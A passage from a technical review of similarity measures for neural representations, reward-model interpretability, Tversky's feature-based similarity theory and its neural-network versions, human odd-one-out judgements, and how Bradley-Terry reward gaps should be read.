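CKA gives the most weight to agreement along high-variance directions. If two networks share one component with variance 100, and each has nine other unrelated components with variance 1, their CKA is 0.999 but their average canonical correlation is only 0.1. When models have a dominant dimension, a high CKA may therefore be little evidence of similarity in the rest of the space. Whitening both networks first sets all the variances to 1, and for networks of equal width, CKA then equals the average squared canonical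 correlation from CCA.

The main argument against CCA is that it discards too much by ignoring every invertible map. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, trace this argument to Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed linear CKA in 2019. If a measure ignores the difference between high-variance and low-variance directions, trained and untrained networks can look alike. CKA also identified corresponding layers better than CCA did, according to *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022).

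CCA also fails completely when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, for the same reason that whitening does. Weighted sums from the two networks can then generally match exactly, so every canonical correlation is 1, even between unrelated networks.

The right measure depends on how the representation will be used. If a new linear layer can adjust freely to the representation and has enough data, applying an invertible linear map to the representation first makes little difference, so CCA is suitable. If a search system will use the representation's cosines, or further training will depend on its distances, the same map matters, and CKA or RSA is more informative. The measures are still partly related. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a linear CKA close to 1 guarantees that a linear map can predict one network's representations well from the other's, but the reverse does not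 hold.

The choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. Phoneticians can place vowels on a plane using two resonances of the vocal tract, so this reference did not depend on the models. Trained speech and audio models had a median RSA score of 0.90, and simple spectral features scored 0.85. Networks with random weights reached 0.50, so a moderately high score is not evidence that a model learned anything from training.

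Khaous and Wisniewski found a difference of 0.0545 between trained models and spectral features. Changing which vowels they compared, while keeping the number of vowels fixed, moved that difference by 0.146 on average, whereas changing the number of vowels moved it by only 0.005. These choices changed the ranking of languages but not the ranking of models. Text may be more or less sensitive than vowels, but anyone who compares two embedding models on a single set of sentences also risks getting a result that depends on which sentences they chose.

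Searching many layers for the best match also inflates the similarity score, because the highest of many scores is high partly by chance. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that statistical corrections for this exist but that studies of representational similarity had not used them.

RSA and CKA depend only on the representations, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) shows, so even a perfect score gives no information about the layers that follow. For example, two reward models with identical representations and reward heads $w$ and $-w$ have a CKA of 1 but rank responses in opposite order.

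### Which parts of a reward model raise the score

Researchers have built many tools for finding out why a language model predicts a particular word. The logit lens, for example, takes the vector at an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally converts the final vector into a score for every word. The result suggests what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In a reward model, developers replace this matrix with the reward head, so these tools do not work unchanged.

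Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, rebuilds them around the reward head's weight vector $w$. In a transformer, each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block to a running total. If $h_0$ is the starting vector and $c_1,\dots,c_m$ are the outputs of the blocks, then

$$h=h_0+\sum_i c_i \qquad\text{and so}\qquad w\cdot h=w\cdot h_0+\sum_i w\cdot c_i.$$

Each term $w\cdot c_i$ is one block's direct contribution to the score. Subtracting the terms for a rejected response from those for the preferred one shows which blocks favour the preferred response. Summing the terms only up to an intermediate layer gives the counterpart of the logit lens.

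The advantage of these contributions over cosines is that they don't depend on a choice of metric, because a change of coordinates that keeps the scores the same also keeps every $w\cdot c_i$ the same. However, the decomposition is less exact than Nadaf suggests, because Llama models rescale the running total before passing it to the head. The scaling factor can differ between responses, so their contributions may not be on quite the same scale.

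Nadaf applied the library to two public reward models built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models, using about 695 preference pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. In the first model, Skywork, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size about 90 per cent of the way through the layers. In the second, ArmoRM, it did so 64 to 78 per cent of the way through, depending on the type of pair. ArmoRM combines nineteen objectives with weights that depend on the prompt. Nadaf used the average of the objectives' directions as $w$, so the results for this model are more approximate. In both models, the last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs.

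A large direct contribution from a block does not mean that the score depends on that block. Nadaf used activation patching to test dependence, replacing a block's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected one and measuring the change in score. On a Skywork pair about helpfulness, the last feed-forward block had the largest direct contribution, at 5.60, but replacing the output of the first feed-forward block had the largest effect, at 30.31. Across the 64 blocks, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged $-0.256$ over three pairs for Skywork and $-0.027$ over three pairs for ArmoRM.

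Nadaf concludes that a block's direct contribution to the score does not predict its causal importance. This is plausible because early blocks influence the score mainly through later ones, and the direct contribution excludes that influence. But six pairs is a small sample, and the patching effects are hard to interpret. Skywork's scores for the two responses in a helpfulness pair differed by only 6.4 on average, so a change of 30 from replacing one block is surprisingly large. The replacement probably produced a mixture of activations that no real response would. The library can flag such mixtures by their Mahalanobis distance from ordinary activations.

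The library also looks for concepts that raise the score. It estimates a direction $v$ for each concept from contrasting texts and computes the direction's cosine with $w$. In Skywork, agreement had the highest cosine, at 0.34. Adding the agreement direction to the model's internal vector $h$ raised the score linearly with the amount added, $\alpha$, at a slope of about 1.0. Nadaf presents this slope as causal evidence alongside the cosine, but for Skywork the two are nearly the same measurement. The slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine for all six concepts. The formula $w\cdot(h+\alpha v)=w\cdot h+\alpha\,w\cdot v$ predicts such a constant ratio when $v$ has a fixed length and there is little further processing between the addition and the head.

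Confidence and hedging are roughly opposites, yet their directions had almost the same cosine with $w$, 0.26 and 0.25. A component common to all six directions would explain this, just as a common component gave two perpendicular vectors a cosine of 0.9. The cosines would then partly measure whatever the contrasting texts have in common, and it would be premature to conclude that Skywork rewards agreement in particular.

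### Whether directions for values form the predicted circle

A researcher can test whether a set of directions has a predicted arrangement, instead of asking what one direction means. Schwartz's theory of basic human values, from psychology, places values around a circle, with compatible values such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity far apart. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have directions arranged this way.

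They used 20 values, spaced 18 degrees apart on a circle, so the theory predicts that two values $k$ steps apart have a similarity of $\cos(18k^{\circ})$. Neighbours should have a similarity of 0.95 and opposites $-1$. For each value, they collected questions with one answer that expresses the value and one that is neutral, then obtained a steering vector, which shifts the model's answers towards the value when added to its internal vectors. Before computing cosines, they subtracted the average of all 20 vectors to remove any component common to them. They then computed the rank correlation between the 190 pairwise cosines and the predicted similarities.

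| Method on Qwen3.5-9B | Pretrained model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw internal vectors | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Average difference between answers | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Same idea, using sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Vector optimised to change the model's answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Methods based on differences between the model's internal vectors recovered part of the circle. Three methods that optimised or approximated a change in behaviour did not, although they shifted answers towards the target value about as well. So a vector can have the intended effect even if its position relative to other vectors isn't meaningful. Instruction tuning weakened the arrangement for every method.

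A correlation of 0.51 leaves most of the variation in the cosines unexplained. The reported p-value, below one in ten trillion, exaggerates the certainty because the 190 cosines come from only 20 vectors. Shuffling the names of the values many times and recomputing the correlation each time would give a fairer test. Related values can also occur in the same arguments, which could make their vectors similar regardless of how the model represents values. Abootorabi and colleagues checked for this using examples chosen mainly for having a single value label. The correlations fell, but the difference between the two groups of methods remained.

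The cosines also depend on the model's coordinates. If the 20 vectors are linearly independent, a change of coordinates that leaves every prediction unchanged could make the circle almost perfect or destroy it. The study's evidence from behaviour avoids this problem because it consists of changes in the model's answers, which do not depend on how anyone measures angles. When Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model towards one value, the methods that recovered more of the circle also tended to make the model choose answers expressing compatible values more often and answers expressing opposing values less often. The experiments covered only language models, and a reward model trained on people's choices could score conflicting values quite differently.

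## Human similarity judgements as a standard

Reimers and Gurevych tested sentence embeddings against human similarity ratings, treating those ratings as the standard a model should meet. Developers can also train on such ratings, so that human judgements determine the distances, which the model's predictions alone do not. But Euclidean distances and angles between embeddings always obey the metric axioms. If human judgements violate those axioms, these distances cannot reproduce the judgements exactly, however much data the model is trained on.

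Most psychological models of similarity in the 1970s represented objects as points in a space and measured similarity by the distances between them. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) questioned each axiom behind this practice. He thought symmetry appeared to be false, the triangle inequality was hardly compelling, and minimality, the rule that the distance from an object to itself is the same for every object, was somewhat problematic.

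### Evidence against the three axioms

The evidence is strongest on symmetry. Tversky paired a more prominent country with a less prominent one in 21 pairs, and asked 69 students which order they preferred for stating each comparison. Sixty-six preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most students put the more prominent country second.

A preference between sentences could be just a habit of speech, so he also asked two groups of 77 students to rate the similarity of the pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first. The paper reports a significance test for this difference (t = 2.92 across the 21 pairs) but not its size, so the asymmetry in ratings may be much smaller than the 66-to-3 split suggests.

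In an experiment that did not depend on wording, Tversky and Yoav Cohen flashed two block letters on a noisy screen, and 32 people pressed a key to say whether the letters were the same. The participants knew one letter, the standard, in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the other letter was contained in the standard, as F is contained in E, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the standard was contained in the other letter.

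In a metric, the distance from an object to itself is always zero, and no distance is smaller. This property, called minimality, fails for human judgements if confusions count as a measure of similarity. In some recognition experiments, people identify an item as a different item more often than as itself. The chance of calling two identical stimuli "same" also varies from one stimulus to another.

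Tversky challenges the triangle inequality with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. A model that compares countries by the angle between their vectors cannot represent this. If Jamaica and Cuba have a cosine of 0.9, and so do Cuba and Russia, each angle is about 26 degrees. The angle between Jamaica and Russia is then at most 52 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.62.

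Ratings alone cannot refute the triangle inequality, because a rating scale has no natural zero. Suppose people's dissimilarities for the three pairs are 1, 1 and 5. These violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfies it and keeps the same order. Tversky accepts that such examples do not necessarily refute the inequality.

People's judgements also depend on whether they are asked about similarity or difference. In one group, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair. In another group, 70 per cent chose the two Germanies as the more different pair. No fixed distance, symmetric or not, can make one pair both closer together and farther apart than another. Tversky explains the result by proposing that people attend more to shared features when judging similarity, and more to distinguishing features when judging difference.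 The two Germanies were familiar enough for people to know many features of both kinds.

The other result concerns context. Tversky asked which of three countries was most similar to Austria and changed only one of the options.

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Hungary, Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Sweden, Hungary, Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky concludes that the third country changed how people grouped the countries, which in turn changed the similarities. Norway makes Scandinavia a natural group and leaves Austria with Hungary. Vote-splitting could explain part of the change, since people who saw Austria as a western country had two western options in the second list. Sweden and Norway together received 40 per cent there, compared with 49 per cent for Sweden in the first list, a much smaller change than Sweden's fall from 49 to 14. But Tversky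 also reports that the hypothesis held when people ranked all the options. Vote-splitting cannot explain that result, because it does not change anyone's ranking of Sweden against Hungary. The average shift across 20 such sets was 9 percentage points, so the shift for Austria was unusually large.

### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative represents an object as a set of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the feature sets of objects $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

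$$S(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A-B)-\beta f(B-A).$$

Here $A\cap B$ contains the shared features, $A-B$ the features that only $a$ has, and $B-A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nonnegative weights. Tversky calls this the contrast model because it contrasts shared features with distinctive ones.

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ share 4 features, 2 belong only to $a$ and 6 only to $b$. Every feature counts as 1, and the weights are $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$. Then

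$$S(a,b)=4-0.8\times2-0.2\times6=1.2,\qquad S(b,a)=4-0.8\times6-0.2\times2=-1.2.$$

So $a$ is more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$. If $a$ is North Korea and $b$ is China, which the students knew more about, the direction matches the experiment. This direction depends on $\alpha$ being larger than $\beta$, which Tversky calls the focusing hypothesis. People concentrate on the subject of a comparison, so its distinctive features reduce the similarity more. With equal weights, the similarity would be 0 in both directions.

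The formula can also account for the other results. It gives an object's similarity to itself as $\theta f(A)$, which is 6 for $a$ and 10 for $b$, so self-similarity varies. A change of question changes $\theta$ relative to the other weights, and a change of context changes $f$, because features that divide the current objects into groups become more salient. But if $f$ can change with every set of options, the model can fit many results after the fact, so it is testable only with a rule for how $f$ changes. Tversky's rule is that features become more salient when they are more useful for classification, which he tested by having separate groups of students sort the countries into pairs.

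He derived the linear formula from conditions on the ordering of similarities, just as economists derive expected utility from conditions on preferences. Similarity must depend only on the three feature sets, and it must rise when shared features are added or distinctive ones removed. If one of these sets is the same for two pairs of objects, its contents must not affect which pair is more similar. Together with two further technical conditions, these imply that a scale $f$ and suitable weights exist. The theorem does not specify the features, so any experiment tests the conditions and the chosen list of features together.

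In one test, 40 students listed the characteristics of 12 vehicles, from bus to sled, and another 48 rated how similar the vehicles were. A prediction from the numbers of shared and distinctive features correlated 0.72 with the ratings. Weighting each feature by how many students had listed it raised the correlation to 0.87. Neither prediction used the ratings to weight individual features, so both are better evidence for feature matching than the correlation of 0.94 that Tversky obtained after fitting the features to the ratings.

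### Whether asymmetry rules out a distance

One reply to Tversky keeps the distance and adds a bias for each object. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, describes a model that Holman proposed and the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in 1991:

$$p(i,j)=F\big[s(i,j)+r(i)+c(j)\big].$$

One model treats the measured similarity of $i$ to $j$ as an increasing function $F$ of a symmetric similarity $s$ and two biases, one for $i$ as the subject of the comparison and one for $j$ as its reference point. A prominent object can therefore receive high scores as a reference point even if the underlying similarity is symmetric. Nosofsky noted that Tversky's model is closely related to this one.

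When the salience of a set is the sum of its features' saliences, a little algebra makes the relation exact. Let $d(a,b)=f(A-B)+f(B-A)$ be the total salience of the features that only one of the two objects has, and let $K=\theta+\alpha+\beta$. Since $2f(A\cap B)=f(A)+f(B)-d(a,b)$, the contrast model becomes

$$S(a,b)=-\tfrac{K}{2}\,d(a,b)+\left(\tfrac{K}{2}-\alpha\right)f(A)+\left(\tfrac{K}{2}-\beta\right)f(B).$$

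In the example, $K=2$ and $d=8$, so the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is $-8+0.2\times6+0.8\times10=1.2$, as before. Because $d$ is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, the contrast model with additive features is a distance plus a bias for each object in each role. Asymmetric ratings therefore cannot distinguish it from the corresponding bias model. A developer can add asymmetry to an ordinary embedding in the same way, by learning two extra numbers per object.

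Johannesson tested a simpler version in which the bias is a ratio of prominences, $p(i,j)=s(i,j)\,P_j/P_i$. Six people rated all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. The model's average relative error was 0.043, compared with 0.154 for a symmetric model. Some of the improvement comes automatically from fitting more parameters to the same 72 ratings. When he estimated the parameters from only some of the ratings, the biased models kept their advantage only if he left out about 15 or fewer.

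In her 1978 reply, Carol Krumhansl attributed asymmetry to crowding. She took the distance between two points and added a term for how densely other points surround each one, weighting the two densities differently. Density is a property of the individual object, so this is another bias model, but it also explains where the bias comes from.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued, more radically, that calling two things similar means almost nothing until someone names the respect in which they are similar. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) examines whether similarity still has any substance after such criticisms. It cites Murphy and Medin's argument, drawn from Tversky's findings, that the question of how similar two objects are has no unique answer, because the weights of features change with context and task. On this view, the example of Jamaica, Cuba and Russia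 does not violate the triangle inequality, because it compares one pair by geography and another by politics, and a distance would work within either respect.

*On the similarity of features* applies a similar criticism to the contrast model. People identify features by judging similarity, so a list of features cannot be a neutral, context-free starting point. For instance, deciding that Cuba and Russia share the feature "communist" already requires treating two different governments as alike.

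Several observations would help to separate these accounts:

- A cycle of asymmetries would count against every bias model. In Nosofsky's formula, $a$ is more similar to $b$ than $b$ is to $a$ exactly when $r(a)-c(a)$ is greater than $r(b)-c(b)$. The direction of asymmetry therefore ranks all the objects in a single order. If the asymmetry ran from $a$ to $b$, from $b$ to $c$ and from $c$ back to $a$, no set of biases could fit. The contrast model with fixed, additive features would fail too.
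- Adding new objects near one member of a pair, without changing what people know about the pair, would test crowding. Krumhansl's account predicts a change in the pair's asymmetry. A fixed-bias account predicts none.
- Naming the respect would test Goodman's objection. If asymmetries and violations of the triangle inequality disappeared when people compared countries by climate alone, the cause would be a switch of respect. If they remained, it would not.
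- Giving both objects the same new feature would separate feature matching from distance. The contrast model predicts a rise in similarity whenever $\theta$ is positive. Adding equal coordinates to two vectors leaves their Euclidean distance unchanged, although it can raise their cosine, as a shared component does in anisotropic embeddings.

Metaphors are a natural place to look for cycles. Tversky observes that "a man is like a tree" implies that the man has roots, whereas "a tree is like a man" implies that the tree has a life history, so reversing a comparison can change which features matter. Johannesson notes that Nosofsky also recognised asymmetries that biases cannot describe.

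Some evidence from category learning favours feature matching over geometric distance. Verguts, Ameel and Storms replaced the geometric distance in ALCOVE, a standard model of how people learn categories, with feature matching. The new model explained people's choices better when some objects lacked a feature, and at least as well when none did. This suggests that which measure works better depends on the objects being compared. Colours and tones vary along a few continuous dimensions, while faces and countries differ in which features they have, a contrast Tversky also drew.

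Software can also produce asymmetric scores from a symmetric similarity measure. In *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)*, Albayrakoglu (2026) compares a source document with a target after removing the vocabulary that the source shares with another source. Swapping the two sources changes the score because different texts enter the calculation, although the cosine itself is symmetric. The paper provides only a synthetic demonstration. Albayrakoglu contrasts the method with recent work on conditional text similarity, in which the question names the attribute to compare, much as Goodman recommended.

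### Tversky's similarity as a network layer

Feature sets are hard to learn by gradient descent because a feature is either in a set or not. Rahnama and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Tversky Similarity*, avoided the difficulty by starting from images that already had labels such as "snow" or "saddle" and learning only the weights. They used Tversky's ratio model,

$$\frac{f(A\cap B)}{f(A\cap B)+\alpha f(A-B)+\beta f(B-A)},$$

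which equals the Jaccard overlap when $\alpha=\beta=1$ and every feature counts as 1. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning (2025), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, learn the features themselves and return to the contrast model:

1. Each feature $k$ is a learned vector $f_k$ in the same space as the objects.
2. An object $x$ has the feature if $x\cdot f_k>0$, and the size of the dot product is the amount of the feature.
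3. The salience of $x$ is the sum of its positive amounts.
4. The measure of the common features combines the two objects' amounts of every feature that both have, for example by taking the smaller amount or the product.
5. The measure of the distinctive features adds up the amounts of features that one object has and the other lacks. An alternative version instead counts how much more one object has of the features they share.

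Suppose $a$ has amounts 2, 1 and $-1$ of three features and $b$ has 3, $-2$ and 4. They share only the first feature, since it is the only one positive in both. The common part is the smaller of its two amounts, 2. The distinctive parts are 1 for $a$ and 4 for $b$. With the weights used earlier, $S(a,b)=2-0.8-0.8=0.4$ and $S(b,a)=2-3.2-0.2=-1.4$.

Doumbouya and colleagues treat the class vectors in a classifier's final linear layer as prototypes and replace the dot product with the Tversky score. They compared the two versions of this layer in ResNet-50, an image network, on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and on photographs of North American birds. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only the last layer, accuracy on birds rose from 36.0 to 44.9 per cent, the 24.7 per cent relative gain reported in the paper's abstract. On digits it rose from 57.4 to 62.3 per cent. When they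 trained the whole pretrained network, the gain was only 0.1 percentage points on each task.

They also tried the layer in the smallest GPT-2 language model on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. In the tied models, the vectors that represent input words are also the prototypes for predicting output words.

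| Starting weights | Tied vectors | Ordinary GPT-2 | Best Tversky version | Change in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | No | 34.85 | 32.31 | +7.7% |
| Pretrained | Yes | 19.99 | 20.46 | +20.2% |
| Random | No | 134.06 | 117.59 | −28.5% |
| Random | Yes | 136.04 | 125.86 | −34.8% |

The abstract's figures of 7.5 per cent lower perplexity and 34.8 per cent fewer parameters come from the last row. Both models in that row are poor, with perplexities more than six times that of the table's best model, the ordinary pretrained GPT-2 with tied vectors. Each Tversky figure is the best of many settings, chosen by the same validation score that the table reports. With the number of features used by the last row's Tversky model, four of the ten ways of combining features beat ordinary GPT-2 and six did worse. The parameter savings are real, but this selection probably accounts for part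 of the perplexity gain.

### Whether the gains support the psychology

None of these experiments compared the networks with human judgements, so a gain in accuracy could have causes that have nothing to do with human similarity. The layer's extra capacity is the likeliest one. In the ResNet experiments, the common features used the product of amounts. Write $u_k$ for the input's amount of feature $k$ and $p_k$ for the prototype's, and let $[\cdot]_+$ replace negative values with zero. The score is then

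$$\sum_k v_k\,[u_k]_+\;-\;\beta\sum_{k:\,u_k\le 0}[p_k]_+,\qquad v_k=\begin{cases}\theta p_k & \text{if } p_k>0,\\ -\alpha & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first sum is an ordinary hidden layer of ReLU units followed by a linear layer with restricted weights. On the bird task it had 224 such units, while the baseline had no hidden layer. The hidden layer also explains why a single Tversky layer can compute exclusive-or, which no single linear layer can do but a small network with one hidden layer can. A fair test of the psychological theory would give the baseline a hidden layer of 224 units. Doumbouya and colleagues acknowledge that extra parameters could have contributed to the image results, and they cite the smaller language models as evidence that the layer can also help when a model has fewer parameters. This evidence addresses the objection about size, but the gains could still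 come from the hidden layer.

The gains also do not require asymmetry, the most visible way the theory departs from a distance. Rahnama and Hüllermeier trained only symmetric versions, with $\alpha=\beta$, because their task was to decide whether two images belonged to the same class. These versions performed very well, while weighted Euclidean and cosine measures did poorly. Another difference may matter more than asymmetry: Tversky's formula ignores features that both objects lack, so two photographs do not count as more alike because neither contains a saddle.

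Two observations in *Tversky Neural Networks* agree with the theory. The trained networks had $\alpha>\beta$, as the focusing hypothesis predicts, and neatly written digits had higher salience than untidy ones, which fits Tversky's claim that well-formed figures are more salient. But a classifier compares an input with a prototype, never the reverse, so the unequal weights may simply reflect what separates the classes. Untidy digits would also activate learned strokes less strongly in many networks. Retraining the networks with $\alpha=\beta$ and testing both versions on Tversky's own country ratings would be much more informative.

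### Training on odd-one-out choices

Asking people to choose is often easier than asking for a number, because raters use scales differently. In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one that belongs least. Choosing $k$ amounts to saying that $i$ and $j$ are the most similar pair. If $s_{ij}$ is the model's similarity for that pair, the usual assumption is

$$P(k\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}},$$

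and the loss is the average of $-\log P$ over people's choices. With similarities of 2, 1 and 0, the model gives the closest pair a probability of 0.67, and the loss is 0.41 if the person agrees. This is the Bradley-Terry model extended from two options to three, with pairs of items in place of responses. A related format fixes one item as an anchor and asks which of the other two is closer to it, which supplies the triplets for the loss described in the first section.

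In an odd-one-out task, the third item provides a context for comparing the other two, so the context effect that Tversky found with Austria influences every answer to some degree. Varying the third item averages over contexts but does not remove their influence. The task also cannot reveal asymmetry, because people choose a pair without ordering the items in it. A model that predicts odd-one-out choices perfectly is therefore no evidence against Tversky's claim that similarity can be asymmetric.

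These choices can remove most of the freedom that ordinary predictions leave in the embeddings. If $s_{ij}=z_i\cdot z_j$, stretching the embeddings changes the predicted choices, and with enough varied items, only rotations and reflections preserve every dot product. However, adding a constant to all the similarities doesn't change the predicted choices, because the constant cancels in the formula. Giving every item the same extra coordinate adds such a constant, so people's choices could determine the Euclidean distances but not the cosines, unless the model also restricts the length of its vectors.

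The method that needs the least computation keeps a trained network fixed and learns a matrix $W$ that maps each representation $h$ to $z=Wh$. The similarity becomes $h_i^{\top}W^{\top}Wh_j$, so people's choices determine the matrix $M=W^{\top}W$, which whitening derives from a covariance. For 1,000-dimensional representations, $M$ can have 500,500 free entries. *THINGS-data* (Hebart et al., 2023) describes the largest public collection, which contains about 4.7 million choices over 1,854 objects. These choices cover less than half a per cent of the possible triplets, and the objects are everyday things, so a flexible $W$ can fit the choices while distorting distinctions that the collection never tests.

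Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found in *Improving Neural Network Representations Using Human Similarity Judgments* that transforming image representations to match human choices improved their broad organisation, but could damage the fine distinctions between neighbouring images that other tasks needed. They added a penalty that preserves each image's local neighbourhood while the transformation rearranges the larger groups to fit the human data. The resulting representations improved anomaly detection and the learning of new classes from a few examples.

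In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues extended the method to whole networks. They first adjusted a strong image model to imitate the human odd-one-out choices, including how divided people were. They then used this model to label a much larger set of image triplets, and fine-tuned other pretrained vision models to reproduce its labels. They tested the fine-tuned models against new human judgements, ranging from broad distinctions such as animal against vehicle to fine ones within a category. The fine-tuned models matched people's choices and uncertainty better. They also generalised better on various standard tasks and were more robust when the test images differed in kind from the training images.

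This study provides better evidence for human judgements as a training signal than the Tversky layers do, because it measured both agreement with people and performance on other tasks. But the teacher model, rather than people, labelled most of the triplets. A weaker network can improve just by imitating a stronger one, so the relevant comparison is between students of the adjusted teacher and students of the original teacher. The benefit also concerns everyday images, where ordinary people know most of what matters, and may not extend to proofs or medical advice.

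### Similarity queries for learning rewards

Robotics researchers have used similarity judgements to learn what a reward should depend on. In *SIRL* (2023), Bobu, Liu and colleagues showed people three robot movements and asked which two were most alike. They trained an embedding on the answers with a triplet loss, then learned rewards on top of it from ordinary preference comparisons. The purpose was to learn from the similarity answers which aspects of a movement people notice, such as how close a cup passes to a laptop, and then to learn from preferences which of those aspects a given person wants more or less of. In simulations and a user study, the embedding helped the robot learn, from limited preference data, rewards that generalised better than the alternatives. The similarity answers can also be reused, since people who disagree about what the robot should do can still share the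 same features.

In the later paper *What Matters to You?* (2023), Tian, Xu and colleagues worked in the other direction, using people's preferences between robot videos to adjust a visual representation so that it would emphasise what people care about in the task. This avoids asking people to judge overall similarity, but it ties the representation more closely to the preferences that shaped it.

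General similarity can be a poor basis for a reward, because a small difference may matter a great deal. Two sets of instructions for a medicine may differ only in the position of a decimal point, and a person asked how alike they are could reasonably answer "almost identical". Suppose the embedding puts them 0.01 apart. For a linear reward, the difference in score is at most the length of the weight vector times this distance, so separating the safe dose from the dangerous one by 2 points would require a weight vector of length at least 200. Equally small differences that don't matter could then change the score a lot too. If the embedding mapped both instructions to the same point, any reward built on it would give them the same score. Asking whether the instructions would have the same effect on a patient would be much more useful than asking whether they are similar.

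### Annotators who compare in different respects

Suppose a triplet contains a dolphin, a shark and a cow. Half the annotators pair the dolphin with the shark because they have similar shapes, and half pair it with the cow because both are mammals. A model trained on the pooled answers gives the two pairs equal similarity, which matches neither group. It would learn the same similarities if every annotator were undecided and chose between the two pairs at random.

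Repeated answers from the same people can distinguish these cases. Suppose each annotator also judges a second triplet with the same structure, such as a whale, a tuna and a horse. If there are two consistent groups of equal size, half of all annotators will choose by shape both times. If everyone is undecided and answers each triplet independently, only a quarter will. A dataset that discards annotators' identities loses this information, even if it keeps every answer.

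Once the groups are visible, a model can give them common coordinates but different weights:

$$s^{(g)}_{ij}=\sum_k w^{(g)}_k\,z_{ik}\,z_{jk}.$$

Psychologists have used models of this kind since around 1970 to describe individual differences. In these models, disagreement between groups can determine the axes. With data from only one group, the embedding can be rotated without changing the fit. If two groups' relative weights differ on every axis, a general rotation would mix the axes and the formula could no longer describe both groups, so the axes can only be reordered or rescaled. The axes along which annotators disagree are also good candidates for the respects in which they compare items, although someone still has to look at the items to name them.

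Experts and novices are a harder case because they differ in knowledge as well as in what they emphasise. Most novices would pair the death cap with the paddy straw mushroom, because both can look pale and plain. A mycologist would pair the death cap with the red-and-white fly agaric, because both belong to the genus *Amanita*. Reweighting the novices' features would not produce the expert's answer if none of those features represents genus. Pooling the two groups' answers is worse. If nine in ten annotators are novices, the model learns to judge similarity mostly by appearance, and collecting more answers in the same proportions only makes it more confident.

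The novices' judgements are still the right standard for a field guide that warns about dangerous lookalikes, because it has to cover the mushrooms an untrained person would confuse. A system that advises whether a mushroom is safe to eat has to distinguish mushrooms by toxicity. Even the expert's judgements of overall similarity may not do this, because *Amanita* also includes edible species, so the system's developers would have to ask experts about toxicity directly.

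## What differences in reward mean

A reward model scores all the responses to a prompt on one scale from worse to better. Similarity judgements don't provide this ranking, because two responses can be very different without either being better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 between two scores means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time, a gap of 2 means 88 per cent and a gap of 4 means 98 per cent. Each extra point multiplies the odds of that preference by about 2.72.

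These gaps measure how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much better it is. If two answers differ only in a spelling mistake, 98 people in 100 may choose the one without it, which gives a gap of 3.9. If one of two medical answers contains a dangerous error that most annotators overlook, perhaps 60 in 100 choose the safe answer, which gives a gap of 0.4. A developer who took the gaps to measure seriousness would conclude that the spelling mistake was almost ten times as serious as the medical error.

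The unit also depends on people disagreeing some of the time. If everyone prefers the same response, a larger reward gap always lowers the loss, so no finite gap is optimal. The gap after training then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights.

### A separate zero for every prompt

The additive constant that comparisons leave undetermined can differ between prompts, because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose two poems score 5 and 3, and two answers to a tax question score $-1$ and $-3$. Adding 10 to both tax scores does not change the fit, but now the worse tax answer outscores the better poem. A neural network shares its weights across prompts, so training will produce some particular set of constants, but a low loss is no reason to trust them.

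The arbitrary constants matter whenever a developer compares scores across prompts. Discarding every response that scores below 2 would keep both poems and drop both tax answers before the shift, but keep all four after it. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the constants. Setting one reference response to zero also removes them, but *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) finds that a poor choice of reference can spread uncertainty to the other scores, and proves that making the scores sum to zero minimises their total variance. Neither method shows whether the average poem is better than the average tax answer, because nobody compared poems with tax answers.

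### Whether the units are equal

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that differences in reward add up. If people prefer A to B 73.1 per cent of the time, and B to C at the same rate, each difference is 1. The difference between A and C must then be 2, so people should prefer A to C 88.1 per cent of the time.

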